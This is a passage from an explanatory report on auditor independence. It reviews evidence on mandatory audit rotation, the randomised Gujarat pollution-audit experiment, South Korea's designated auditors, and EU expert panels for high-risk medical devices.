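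Another way to judge a new auditor is by the issues it focuses on. Since the 2014 reform, audit reports on listed companies, banks and insurers in the EU have had to describe the issues that mattered most in the audit, known as key audit matters, such as the value of an acquired business or the timing of sales. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) compared these matters from year to year in 6,103 reports on 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022.

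| Average per report | No change | New partner | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key audit matters | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| Added since the previous year | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Dropped since the previous year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Share of matters that were new | 19% | 22% | 37% |

After allowing for differences between companies, Federsel estimates that a new audit firm raises the share of new matters by 18.2 percentage points and a new partner raises it by 2.9. Forced and voluntary changes had similar effects, and these lasted only for the year of the change. Earlier studies of South Africa and China also found that the topics changed with a new firm but not with a new partner.

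A new firm therefore does not simply follow its predecessor's file, but it mostly replaces old topics with new ones, so the total number of topics hardly rises. Some of the change may reflect the new firm's own method for ranking risks and not anything the previous firm had missed. The study does not show that a new firm finds more errors by examining different topics.

This may be why the Italian and European results seem to conflict. A new firm can take a fresh approach and still miss something in its first year that the old firm would have known about.

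### The first and last years

Dutch evidence supports the concern about first-year audits. The Netherlands decided in 2012 to introduce an eight-year limit for audit firms, and many listed companies changed auditor before the government abandoned the plan in favour of the EU rule. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) examined company reports for 2012 to 2016 and found that errors were more likely in first-year audits. It also surveyed people involved in the system and found broad support for rotation, even among auditors. That support suggests that the burden of the rule is tolerable, but it is weak evidence that audits improved.

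American companies that changed audit firm voluntarily had a similar experience. In the 431 cases that Gipper and colleagues studied, inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit, and the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The new auditors may therefore have been more willing to criticise the client while making more mistakes. However, companies often change auditors because something has gone wrong, which could explain part of both results.

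The most interesting evidence on auditors' last years before mandatory rotation comes from Italy before 2006. At that time, a client could reappoint its audit firm after three years and again after six, but not after nine. The auditor could therefore gain a renewal by pleasing the client in its first two terms, but not in its third. Horton and colleagues report that Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2016 that audited accounts were more cautious in the third term than in the first two.

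DeAngelo's argument predicts this, but auditors may also have become stricter because they knew the company better by then or because a rival was about to take over. An earlier study by Cameran and colleagues found that accounts were less cautious in the first three years than in the following six, which suggests learning explains at least some of the pattern.

There is less evidence that departing auditors neglect their work. In the American data, partners spent fewer hours on a client towards the end of their five years, but the measures of quality did not decline. The partners may simply have become more efficient. With large and complex clients, the new partner often shadows the outgoing one before the handover, so total partner hours rise in the last year. According to Federsel, however, an experiment by the accounting researcher Winn found that partners made less effort before they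 rotated, although stricter enforcement reduced the problem.

### What 128 studies add up to

Florio reviewed 128 empirical studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Forty-three were favourable to rotation, 41 unfavourable and 33 neutral, while 11 had mixed results for firm and partner rotation. Of the 92 studies that dealt mainly with audit quality, 32 were favourable and 29 unfavourable.

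A count like this should not carry much weight, because it treats a survey of 21 people the same as a study with tens of thousands of observations. Many of the studies also did not examine compulsory rotation. Of the 80 that covered only firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, including 26 from the United States.

Researchers in those countries mostly compared companies that had kept their auditor for a long time with companies that had hired a new one. Long relationships tended to go with better accounts and less fraud. But a company in financial trouble may fall out with its auditor, or look for one that will approve its accounts. Its accounts would then be worse for reasons unrelated to how long it kept its auditor. A rule that forces healthy companies to change auditor might have a different effect.

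The results are more favourable where the rule was actually in force. Studies based on company data from Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey found positive or neutral effects on audit quality. However, several studies in Indonesia and South Korea found that quality fell under firm rotation and recovered after its repeal. Other studies of South Korea found no effect or an improvement.

Reviewers don't always agree on what a single study found. Florio counts a 2015 study of Italy, which Florio co-authored, as evidence that firm rotation is beneficial. Federsel describes the same study as finding an improvement only when companies moved between smaller audit firms, and Horton and colleagues say it found no significant effect in the year of the change or the year before. These descriptions may all be accurate, since a study can test several things, but they make the difference between 43 favourable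 and 41 unfavourable results look even less meaningful.

Only 12 of the 128 studies were mainly about the auditor's independence, which is the main reason for rotation. Their results were mostly positive. The studies based on company data found that firm rotation helped, while the experiments generally found that it didn't affect how independent the auditor seemed to people. This modestly supports the idea that rotation makes auditors report more truthfully, and it is compatible with auditors detecting fewer problems in their first year.

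### Fees and the largest firms

An auditor that expects to earn a surplus for years has a reason to offer a low price at the start. American audit firms charged new clients much lower fees in the first year, even though they worked many more hours, and made up most of the difference over the first five years. The pattern was similar but weaker after a change of partner, which gave clients a chance to bargain. In the Netherlands, de Jong and colleagues found first-year discounts for the larger and more prestigious clients.

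A discount saves the company money, but it comes when the auditor most needs time to learn. De Jong and colleagues suspect that it makes first-year errors worse. The American firms did put in the extra hours despite the lower fees, so a discount does not necessarily mean less work. But rotation repeats this risky first year every time an auditor reaches the limit. The company also has to pay for a tender and spend staff time explaining the business to the new auditors.

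The EU hoped that rotation would also give smaller audit firms a chance to compete. In 2011, the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had more than 85 per cent of the market in most member states. A company may have fewer than four realistic choices, because a firm that sells it certain other services cannot also audit it.

Most companies that change auditor stay within the Big Four. In Federsel's sample, 398 of the 555 changes of firm (72 per cent) were from one Big Four firm to another. Seventy-seven companies moved from the Big Four to a smaller firm and 37 moved in the opposite direction, so the smaller firms gained a net 40 clients.

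This small shift might have happened without the rule. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) tests this by comparing companies under the EU rule with unlisted companies, companies in the United States and companies in Italy, where rotation was already compulsory. It concludes that the largest audit firms' dominance fell little or not at all.

The lack of new competitors may also weaken the embarrassment effect. When the same four firms keep taking over one another's clients, each has some reason not to criticize its predecessor too harshly, because one of the others will soon review its own work. None of these studies tests this, and a firm could equally well use a rival's mistakes to win business.

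### Lead auditors at notified bodies

The MDR applies a form of partner rotation to medical devices. Section 3.6 of Annex IX requires a notified body to rotate the members of its assessment teams at appropriate intervals. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The MDR's three-year limit for lead auditors is shorter than the American or European limit for audit partners, but the MDR does not limit how long the notified body can keep the client. In DeAngelo's terms, the notified body still stands to earn fees from the client with no end date, and the new lead auditor works for that body. The section also sets no minimum break before a lead auditor can return, so two people could in principle take turns for decades.

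The words "as a general rule" allow exceptions. This is probably sensible, because a small notified body may have only one or two people who understand a particular kind of device. Replacing an expert with someone who doesn't know the technology could easily do more harm than letting the expert audit the same manufacturer for years.

The rule might have helped a little with PIP. A new lead auditor could have read the earlier findings on sterilisation and complaint handling and taken a stricter view without having to criticise their own earlier judgement. However, they would have had the same employer and client, and would still not have been in the habit of adding up gel purchases. The American results give little reason to expect that changing the lead auditor alone would bring a large improvement.

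If the European Commission's plan for less frequent surveillance audits becomes law and the three-year limit stays, a lead auditor would audit a manufacturer with a good record only once or twice before handing over. The auditor would be less likely to become too friendly with the manufacturer, but would also have little time to learn how the factory works. A limit based on the number of audits would make more sense under that schedule.

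Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the three-year rule. Notified bodies could provide the data for one fairly easily, because their files show who led each audit and what that person found. Researchers could compare an outgoing lead auditor's last audit of a manufacturer with the successor's first. Because the rule sets the date of most changes of auditor, a difference would be less likely to reflect trouble at the company. If successors consistently found more serious problems, the outgoing auditors had probably become too lenient, unless the newcomers were raising false alarms. Having a third auditor repeat some of the checks would help to show which explanation was right.

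## Random assignment of auditors and re-checks of their work

A company that has to change auditors still chooses and pays the next one, so a reputation for leniency can help an auditor win new clients. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the rules let an audit firm check the same factory's pollution for at most three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the EU's ten years for company accounts. Even so, most of the factories that exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution got reports saying that they complied.

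In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a factory no longer controls who audits it or what the auditor earns. They ran the experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, which was also their partner in a separate study of inspections.

### Cheap audits that nobody trusted

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The penalties looked severe on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

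Audits were priced so low that many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), and some auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. A full set of measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

Everyone involved seems to have known this. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored the results.

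### How the new system worked

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which ran for the 2009 and 2010 audit years, and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept the result. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings, from a central pool raised for the study. The fee covered the measurements and left a modest profit.

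Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In these back-checks, they measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, without notice and typically about ten days after the audit. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they weren't competing for the business of the plants they checked.

A 20 per cent chance may sound low, but it adds up. By the formula for random samples, an auditor who makes up the results of ten visits has an 89 per cent chance that a back-check will cover at least one of them. A single mismatch proves little, however, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day. The researchers therefore scored each auditor on many readings together. For each pollutant, they took the auditor's reading minus the back-check reading and divided it by the standard deviation of the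 back-check readings, so that different pollutants became comparable. They averaged the results for six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution, and combined the two averages:

accuracy score = (average water difference + average air difference) / 2

A score of zero means that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score means that the auditor reported too little pollution.

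The score had no stated consequences in the first year but determined the auditor's pay in the second. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, but an auditor who moved from the bottom group to the top earned 50 per cent more. Because the scheme ranked auditors against one another, a quarter of them would have received the lowest fee even if all had become fairly accurate.

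### Readings bunched just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants had no warning that this might happen, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator.

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors also reported readings between three quarters of the limit and the full limit for 73 per cent of plants.

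The auditors apparently wrote down a safe number without knowing whether the plant was dirty or clean. Only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in the band where the auditors' readings bunched. Many of the others were far above the limit, and some were much lower than the auditors tended to report. The back-checks would have shown the same bunching if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most of them could barely meet.

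Advance notice could explain part of the gap. Auditors arranged their visits with the plant, while the back-checks were a surprise, so a plant could have run its filters properly for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But advance notice would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or how auditors could afford to take them at the prices they charged. It also can't explain the improvement under the new system, where auditors still announced their visits.

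### More truthful reports and less pollution

The table compares the auditors' readings with the back-checks under each system. The second pair of rows covers all the air and water pollutants and comes from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
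| All readings within the limit, auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, back-checks | 56% | 62% |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 under the new one, a reduction of 81 per cent. Some false reporting remained, since the auditors' particulate readings still bunched below the limit far more than the back-check readings did.

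Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the effect was at least as large. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The new system therefore did not work by attracting more honest auditors. The firms knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive.

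About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had submitted audit reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate is less certain than the result for false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

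The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, probably because, as in the inspection study, they were the ones that faced serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. Moderate polluters therefore had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported truthfully.

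### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue, convincingly but without testing it, that some parts would be weak alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and carry on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, despite the back-checks. And random assignment without a regulated fee could leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

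The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. During the first year, reported pollution at plants under the new system gradually fell, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, then started falling again. The plants probably didn't become dirtier just as their auditors' contracts changed. Most likely, auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year and did so less once accuracy affected their pay.

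Every auditor in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time, so there was no randomly chosen group without it. The researchers had also just used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the score worked. Some auditors may have responded to seeing their own errors, or to learning that someone was comparing the numbers.

Back-checks may also improve accuracy on their own, though Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative. When the colleges began to check plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants became more accurate at the others, even though they could earn no bonus and the plants still chose and paid them.

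They also roughly estimated that the extra monitoring, the auditors' additional work and the plants' new equipment cost about $1,300 per plant, against $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The benefits depend on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does, and the costs exclude running the new equipment. Two years may also be too short to judge the reform, because auditors and back-checkers who meet every season could eventually collude, and the back-checkers' work would then need checking too.

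### What Gujarat kept

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report to the non-profit that funded the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues recommended that Gujarat assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee and hire outside experts for back-checks. They did not recommend the bonus, although the evidence for it was fairly good.

The regulator adopted all three recommendations in January 2015, according to the funder, 3ie. Since that March, software has matched auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. The plants now pay the fixed fee themselves. This is probably only slightly worse than paying auditors from a central pool, because a plant that can't choose its auditor or change the price has little to bargain with, though it could still offer a bribe.

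Random assignment was still in force in 2020, when the regulator postponed that year's draw because of the pandemic, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). It is less clear how well the whole system works. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits public spending, examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 for a review of air pollution in the state. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of that review, describes mismatches between the auditors' readings and those from the regulator's inspections and automatic monitors. Only six of the reports estimated the total amount a plant emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors.

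This is disappointing, but it does not show that the old corruption had returned. The chapter does not report how large the mismatches were or whether the auditors' figures were too low, and readings from different days will always differ somewhat. Many of the reports also covered power stations, refineries and other large plants very unlike the textile factories in the experiment. The results of the regulator's own back-checks would be the best evidence, but the chapter does not mention them. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not make the comparison themselves.

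The same chapter raises doubts about whether the regulator can use accurate reports. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of industries it supervised more than tripled, to almost 31,000, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment elsewhere, but the idea has spread within India. The national clean air programme encouraged other states to copy Gujarat's scheme. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits, which require random assignment of auditors. The ministry left the fees to later guidelines. The agency in charge must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating their measurements. Another clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by the company,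 which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

India may therefore end up with randomly assigned auditors but without the checks that made lying risky. The system is new, and on 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency to run it and had just published a list of eligible bidders.

### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea also takes the choice of auditor away from companies, but only part of the time. For many years it did this only to companies with poor accounts or weak governance. Kim and Kim explain that since 2019, under a revised audit law, a company may choose its own auditor for six years in a row, and the regulator then appoints one for the next three. The rule applies to listed companies and some large unlisted ones.

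During those three years, the managers cannot threaten to replace an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts. They can during the six years of free choice, but the auditor knows that a firm the company did not choose will eventually take over the file. This should strengthen the embarrassment effect, particularly towards the end of the six years.

The regulator sorts audit firms into four groups by size and ability to pay damages, rather than using a simple lottery. Only firms in the top group could audit listed companies with assets of 2 to 5 trillion won, but in July 2026 the regulator proposed opening this work to second-group firms with high scores for quality (Sung 2026, *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고*). Like Gujarat's bonus, this would reward good auditing with money, in the form of larger clients.

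The system is still running. About 2,700 companies had until 15 September 2026 to send the regulator the data it needs to designate auditors, according to Edaily's *금감원, 감사인 지정자료 제출 안내…2700여곳 대상* (2026).

### Korean fees and audit quality

Korea did not fix the fees of designated auditors, and the audited company still pays them. Companies cannot switch to another auditor, and they complain that they have to pay whatever the designated one asks. The average audit fee of listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. One company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in a single year, an extreme case described in Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*.

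Designation was only one cause of the increase. The same reform set standard hours for audits and required auditors to examine companies' internal controls, both of which mean more work. Some of the old fees may also have been too low for a proper audit, as they were in Gujarat. But when a regulator chooses the auditor and leaves the fee open, the power to threaten passes from the client to the auditor. Gujarat's flat fee avoided this, though a flat fee would be much harder to set for audits of company accounts, because the work varies far more between companies than between textile factories.

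The evidence on quality is mixed. Kim and Kim studied earnings smoothing, in which managers move profits between years to make them look steadier, and found that designation was associated with better financial reporting. Other measures gave the same result. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020), an earlier study, also concluded that designation may improve audits, and suggested it for companies that try to manipulate their profits. Designated auditors seem to put in more effort. In 2020 they worked longer hours than auditors whom companies had chosen freely, even among companies that had just changed auditor.

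In 2023, however, the Korean Accounting Association found no clear improvement in audit quality in research commissioned by the regulator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. The same newspaper's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports a related objection, that any benefit comes from replacing the auditor and would be the same if the company picked the replacement. Under the Korean rule, a company usually gets a new auditor when it loses the right to choose one, so comparing audits before and after designation cannot separate the two effects. The difference in working hours among companies with new auditors suggests that the regulator's choice has some effect of its own. But an auditor that can set its own fee also has a reason to work more hours, and more hours do not always make an audit better.

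Choi Woon-yeol, who heads the Korean accountants' institute, believes that designation improved audits but that firms undercut one another once it ends and companies can choose their auditors again. He suggested barring firms from designated work if they charge too little, according to Metro's *최운열 "감사품질 훼손하는 과당경쟁 막아야"…회계개혁 후속과제 제시* (2026). The institute's members would earn more if fees stayed high, but the regulator is worried too. In October it announced a review of companies whose audit hours had fallen sharply, citing clients who expect a discount because auditors now use AI, and competition between audit firms (Park, *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토*, 2026).

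According to Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026), the regulator will reconsider periodic designation from scratch in 2027 because fees have risen substantially and studies have not confirmed that audits improved. It could get better evidence during the review by letting a randomly chosen group of companies pick their own new auditor when their six years end, while it designates one for the rest. Both groups would then have a new auditor and would differ only in who chose it. The regulator would also need independent accountants to repeat part of the audit work in both groups, because published accounts are only an indirect guide to audit quality.

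## Expert scrutiny of high-risk devices

The engineering colleges in Gujarat checked auditors by repeating their measurements. Under the MDR, a panel of outside doctors and scientists can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence for some of the riskiest medical devices before the notified body issues a certificate. The panel does not test the device or visit the factory, and the notified body may certify the device even if the panel objects.

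### A compromise after PIP

The PIP scandal led to calls for a public authority to approve high-risk devices, as already happens with medicines. The European Parliament asked for this in a resolution of June 2012. A public authority would not lose a client by refusing approval. Device makers replied that this would delay new treatments, and the European Commission preferred to keep the notified bodies.

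Under the old rules, European patients could get innovative devices several years before Americans did, but sometimes on weak evidence that led to withdrawals later, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices and Regulation (EU)2017/746* (2025). The Commission counts a lack of scientific expertise among the causes of the safety scandals of that time, but does not think the scandals showed the whole system to be flawed. The MDR adopted a compromise in which notified bodies still decide, but independent experts can comment first.

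### Which devices go to a panel

Article 54 of the MDR (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) sets out the clinical evaluation consultation procedure. It covers implants in class III, the highest risk class, such as artificial heart valves, hip replacements and breast implants. It also covers powered devices in class IIb, one class lower, that give medicines or remove them from the body, such as infusion pumps.

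The notified body can skip the procedure when it renews an MDR certificate, or when the EU has adopted common specifications that explain how to evaluate that type of device. It can also do so for a modified version of a device that the same manufacturer already sells for the same purpose, if it is satisfied that the changes do not worsen the balance of benefits and risks.

In practice, the exemption for modified devices keeps most devices out of expert scrutiny. *Second Report on the European Clinical Evaluation Consultation Procedure (CECP)* (Crawford and Loh, 2024) summarises the European Commission's figures for July 2022 to June 2023. Thirteen notified bodies assessed 353 devices of the kinds that Article 54 covers. They exempted 317, including 314 because they were modifications of existing devices.

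The number is so high partly because official guidance counts devices approved under the old directives as already on the market. A manufacturer can therefore move an old implant to the new system without any panel reviewing it, although weak evidence under the directives was one of the reasons for creating the panels. The notified body also decides for itself whether a modification is harmless, a judgement that a second opinion ought to test. It must notify the national authorities and the Commission of each exemption and attach its assessment, so they can at least question it.

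### From the file to the opinion

The process begins with the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, a review of all the relevant data on how the device performs in patients. The evaluation need not include a clinical trial of the device itself, and the law does not require a comparison with other treatments, as *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* points out.

The notified body checks this evaluation and must conclude in a written report whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the evidence supports every use the manufacturer claims, and whether the manufacturer has a good plan for collecting more data after the device goes on sale. It then sends this report and the manufacturer's clinical documents to the panels' secretariat, which moved from the Commission to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2022.

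A group of screening experts decides within 21 days whether the file needs an opinion. The MDR gives them three criteria:

- the device or the procedure for using it is new and could have a major effect on health
- there are new and scientifically valid concerns about that type of device, for example about a material or about what happens if it fails
- reports of serious incidents with that type of device have increased significantly

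If none of these applies, the notified body can go ahead. Otherwise, a panel for the relevant specialty, such as orthopaedics or the circulatory system, must write an opinion within 60 days of receiving the file. If the panel misses the deadline, the notified body can proceed without the opinion.

The notified body must give the expert panel's opinion "due consideration". If the panel finds the evidence insufficient, the notified body must, where necessary, advise the manufacturer to limit the device to certain patients, carry out further studies or change the instructions. It can also shorten the certificate's validity or attach other restrictions. If it does not follow the panel's advice, it must fully justify this in its report, and the Commission publishes the justification with the opinion.

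In some related cases, EU law lets public experts veto a private certifier's decision. When an implant contains a medicine, such as a drug-coated stent, the notified body must consult a medicines authority about that substance and may not issue the certificate if the authority's opinion is unfavourable. Lawmakers gave public experts no such veto over the stent itself.

### After the certificate, and for diagnostics

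The MDR's mechanism for scrutiny, Article 55, starts only once the certificate exists. The notified body must send the national authorities its assessment report, the instructions for use, a summary of the device's safety and performance, any expert panel opinion and, if it disagreed with the panel, its reasons. An authority with reasonable concerns can then investigate the device or the notified body's work, and restrict the device or take it off the market. A public authority can therefore overrule the notified body, but only on its own initiative and perhaps after surgeons have begun to implant the device.

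Class D diagnostics, such as blood-screening tests, have their own consultation when a notified body certifies a type of test for the first time and no common specifications exist for it. The experts comment directly on the manufacturer's report on the test's performance, without a screening stage. Their views do not bind the notified body. However, if an EU reference laboratory exists for that type of test, the notified body cannot issue a certificate when the laboratory's opinion is unfavourable.

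### Files and opinions since 2021

The figures below come from EMA's *Key figures in 2024* and EMA's *Key figures in 2025*.

| Year | Device files screened | Opinions on devices | Consultations on diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 | 1 |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 | 4 |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 277 | 31 | 22 |

EMA's own text gives slightly lower numbers for 2025, with 115 files screened and 11 needing an opinion. The panels have given opinions on about 11 per cent of the files they screened. The Commission had predicted 10 to 20 per cent when the first files arrived, according to Medtech Insight's *Expert Panel Review Likely For Just 10% To 20% Of Files Submitted*.

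The share is much smaller if the total includes the devices that notified bodies exempted. In the year to June 2023, the panels received 35 files and decided to give opinions on four of them, or about 1 per cent of the 353 devices of the relevant kinds.

According to Crawford and Loh, in most opinions the experts found limits in the evidence the manufacturer had or planned to collect, and recommended more data. Medtech Insight's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* describes the tenth opinion, which also asked for a review of the device's risks, as typical of those before it. This does not mean that notified bodies usually accept weak evidence, because the screening experts pick mostly novel devices, for which evidence is bound to be limited, and specialists can nearly always think of another study worth doing.

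Nobody appears to have published how many certificates changed because of an opinion, or how many manufacturers gave up on certification. The MDR calls for an annual overview of the procedure, but in March 2026 the European Commission's website still listed only two, the later one covering the period to June 2023. Many recent opinions are not yet public, apparently because the notified body has not made its final decision. EMA lists the opinions awaiting the end of the assessment separately, in its *List of clinical evaluation consultation procedure (CECP) opinions issued for medical devices*.

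There are no good figures on delay, but the legal deadlines allow a rough estimate. Certifying both a product and a quality system usually takes 13 to 24 months, according to the European Commission. The 21 days of screening therefore add about 3 to 5 per cent, and the full 60 days add 8 to 15 per cent. A manufacturer that has to run a new clinical study will wait much longer, but that delay comes from the missing evidence. For the roughly nine in ten files that get no opinion, the procedure adds at most three weeks, plus the time to prepare the documents.

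### Doctors reading about materials

In the main independent analysis, *EU's Medical Device Expert Panels*, Watson and Richmond (2024) examined the first ten published opinions and the backgrounds of the 75 members of the four panels that wrote them. They scored each member from 0 to 2 for expertise in clinical, technical and biological matters, and scored each opinion for how much it covered these matters.

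Nearly all the panel members were clinicians. On the panel for the circulatory system, which deals with heart valves and stents, the average score for academic training was 2.00 in clinical subjects, 0.12 in engineering and close to zero in biology. The opinions followed the same pattern, averaging 1.95 for clinical content, 0.40 for technical content and 0.50 for biological content. Four of the seven opinions from 2022 did not discuss laboratory or animal tests.

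This gap is serious because the scandals behind the MDR were largely about materials and design. PIP filled its implants with the wrong silicone, and some metal-on-metal hip joints shed tiny metal particles into the surrounding tissue. Watson and Richmond argue that engineers and toxicologists might have understood these dangers from tests that a review of clinical trials would not cover. Implants can also fail years after a trial has ended.

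The panels' membership is only part of the explanation. A panel receives the clinical documents but not the full results of laboratory tests, and its template covers only the clinical evidence. Some panels raised concerns about a battery or the body's reaction to a material, but wrote that they had too little information to judge. Adding engineers would achieve little unless the notified body also sent the panel the engineering file.

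The study covers only the first two years, and it measured what the opinions discussed, not whether they were right. Even a perfect panel would not have stopped PIP, because the company's file described the approved gel and not the one it used. A panel might have stopped the metal hips, because the manufacturers sold the devices they had described but had poor evidence for them. Expert scrutiny helps when certifiers accept files too easily, but it does little about manufacturers who depart from their files.

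### Whether the right files reach a panel

None of the three screening criteria concerns the quality of the notified body's work. A careless assessment of an ordinary hip replacement gives no ground for an opinion if the device is not new and there are no fresh concerns about hip replacements in general, while a novel heart valve may well get an opinion however well it was assessed. The criteria make sense if the aim is to help notified bodies with difficult devices, but they are a poor way to find notified bodies that make mistakes.

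The screening also seems to have become more selective. In 2021 and 2022 the panels gave ten opinions on 38 files, or 26 per cent. From 2023 to 2025 they gave 21 on 239, or 9 per cent. A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps notified bodies sent more routine files as more manufacturers moved to the new rules, or perhaps the screening experts set a higher threshold for requiring an opinion as the workload grew. The published totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

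EMA could test the filter by having panels review a small random sample of the files that the screening experts do not select and of the devices that notified bodies exempt. If the panels criticised the evidence for these devices nearly as often as for those they already review, the filter would be missing many devices that need scrutiny. If they rarely did, the Commission would have a good argument for keeping the current system. A 5 per cent sample of the 317 exempted devices would have meant about 16 extra opinions in a year when there were only four, so the panels would need more money and more members. EMA could start with a smaller sample, but it would then need several years to get a clear answer.

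### Whether an advisory opinion changes anything

Crawford and Loh report that no notified body submitted a justification for not following a panel's advice in the year to June 2023. This is weak evidence that the advice works without being binding, because there were only a few opinions, some assessments were probably unfinished, and much of the advice was to collect more data. A notified body can follow such advice by asking the manufacturer for a study after the device goes on sale, which it may have planned to do anyway. Watson and Richmond call for more openness about how notified bodies respond. Without it, nobody can tell whether the advice led to a real change or only a nominal one.

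Although the panel's opinions are legally only advice, there are still reasons to expect them to have some effect. A notified body that ignores a critical opinion has to defend its decision in public and draws the attention of national authorities under Article 55. Ignoring the opinion could also be costly in court, because a patient's lawyer would probably argue that a critical opinion from a public panel is the kind of evidence that obliges a notified body to act under the *Schmitt* judgment.

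A binding opinion would be clearer, but it would make the panel responsible for approving the device. The experts would need the full file, more time, and probably a way for manufacturers to appeal. That would come close to the public approval system that lawmakers declined to create. A simpler change would be for the notified body to publish a short reply to every opinion, whether or not it agrees, listing what it changed in the certificate.

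### Whether notified bodies are more careful

A notified body could do better work if it knows that a panel may read the file, even when no opinion follows. If each file has an 11 per cent chance of an opinion, a notified body that sends ten files has about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one. Each published opinion carries the notified body's identification number, so competitors, clients and regulators can see whose assessment the panel criticised. Four of the six opinions on the circulatory system in the European Commission's list concern the same notified body, although it may certify more heart devices than the others.

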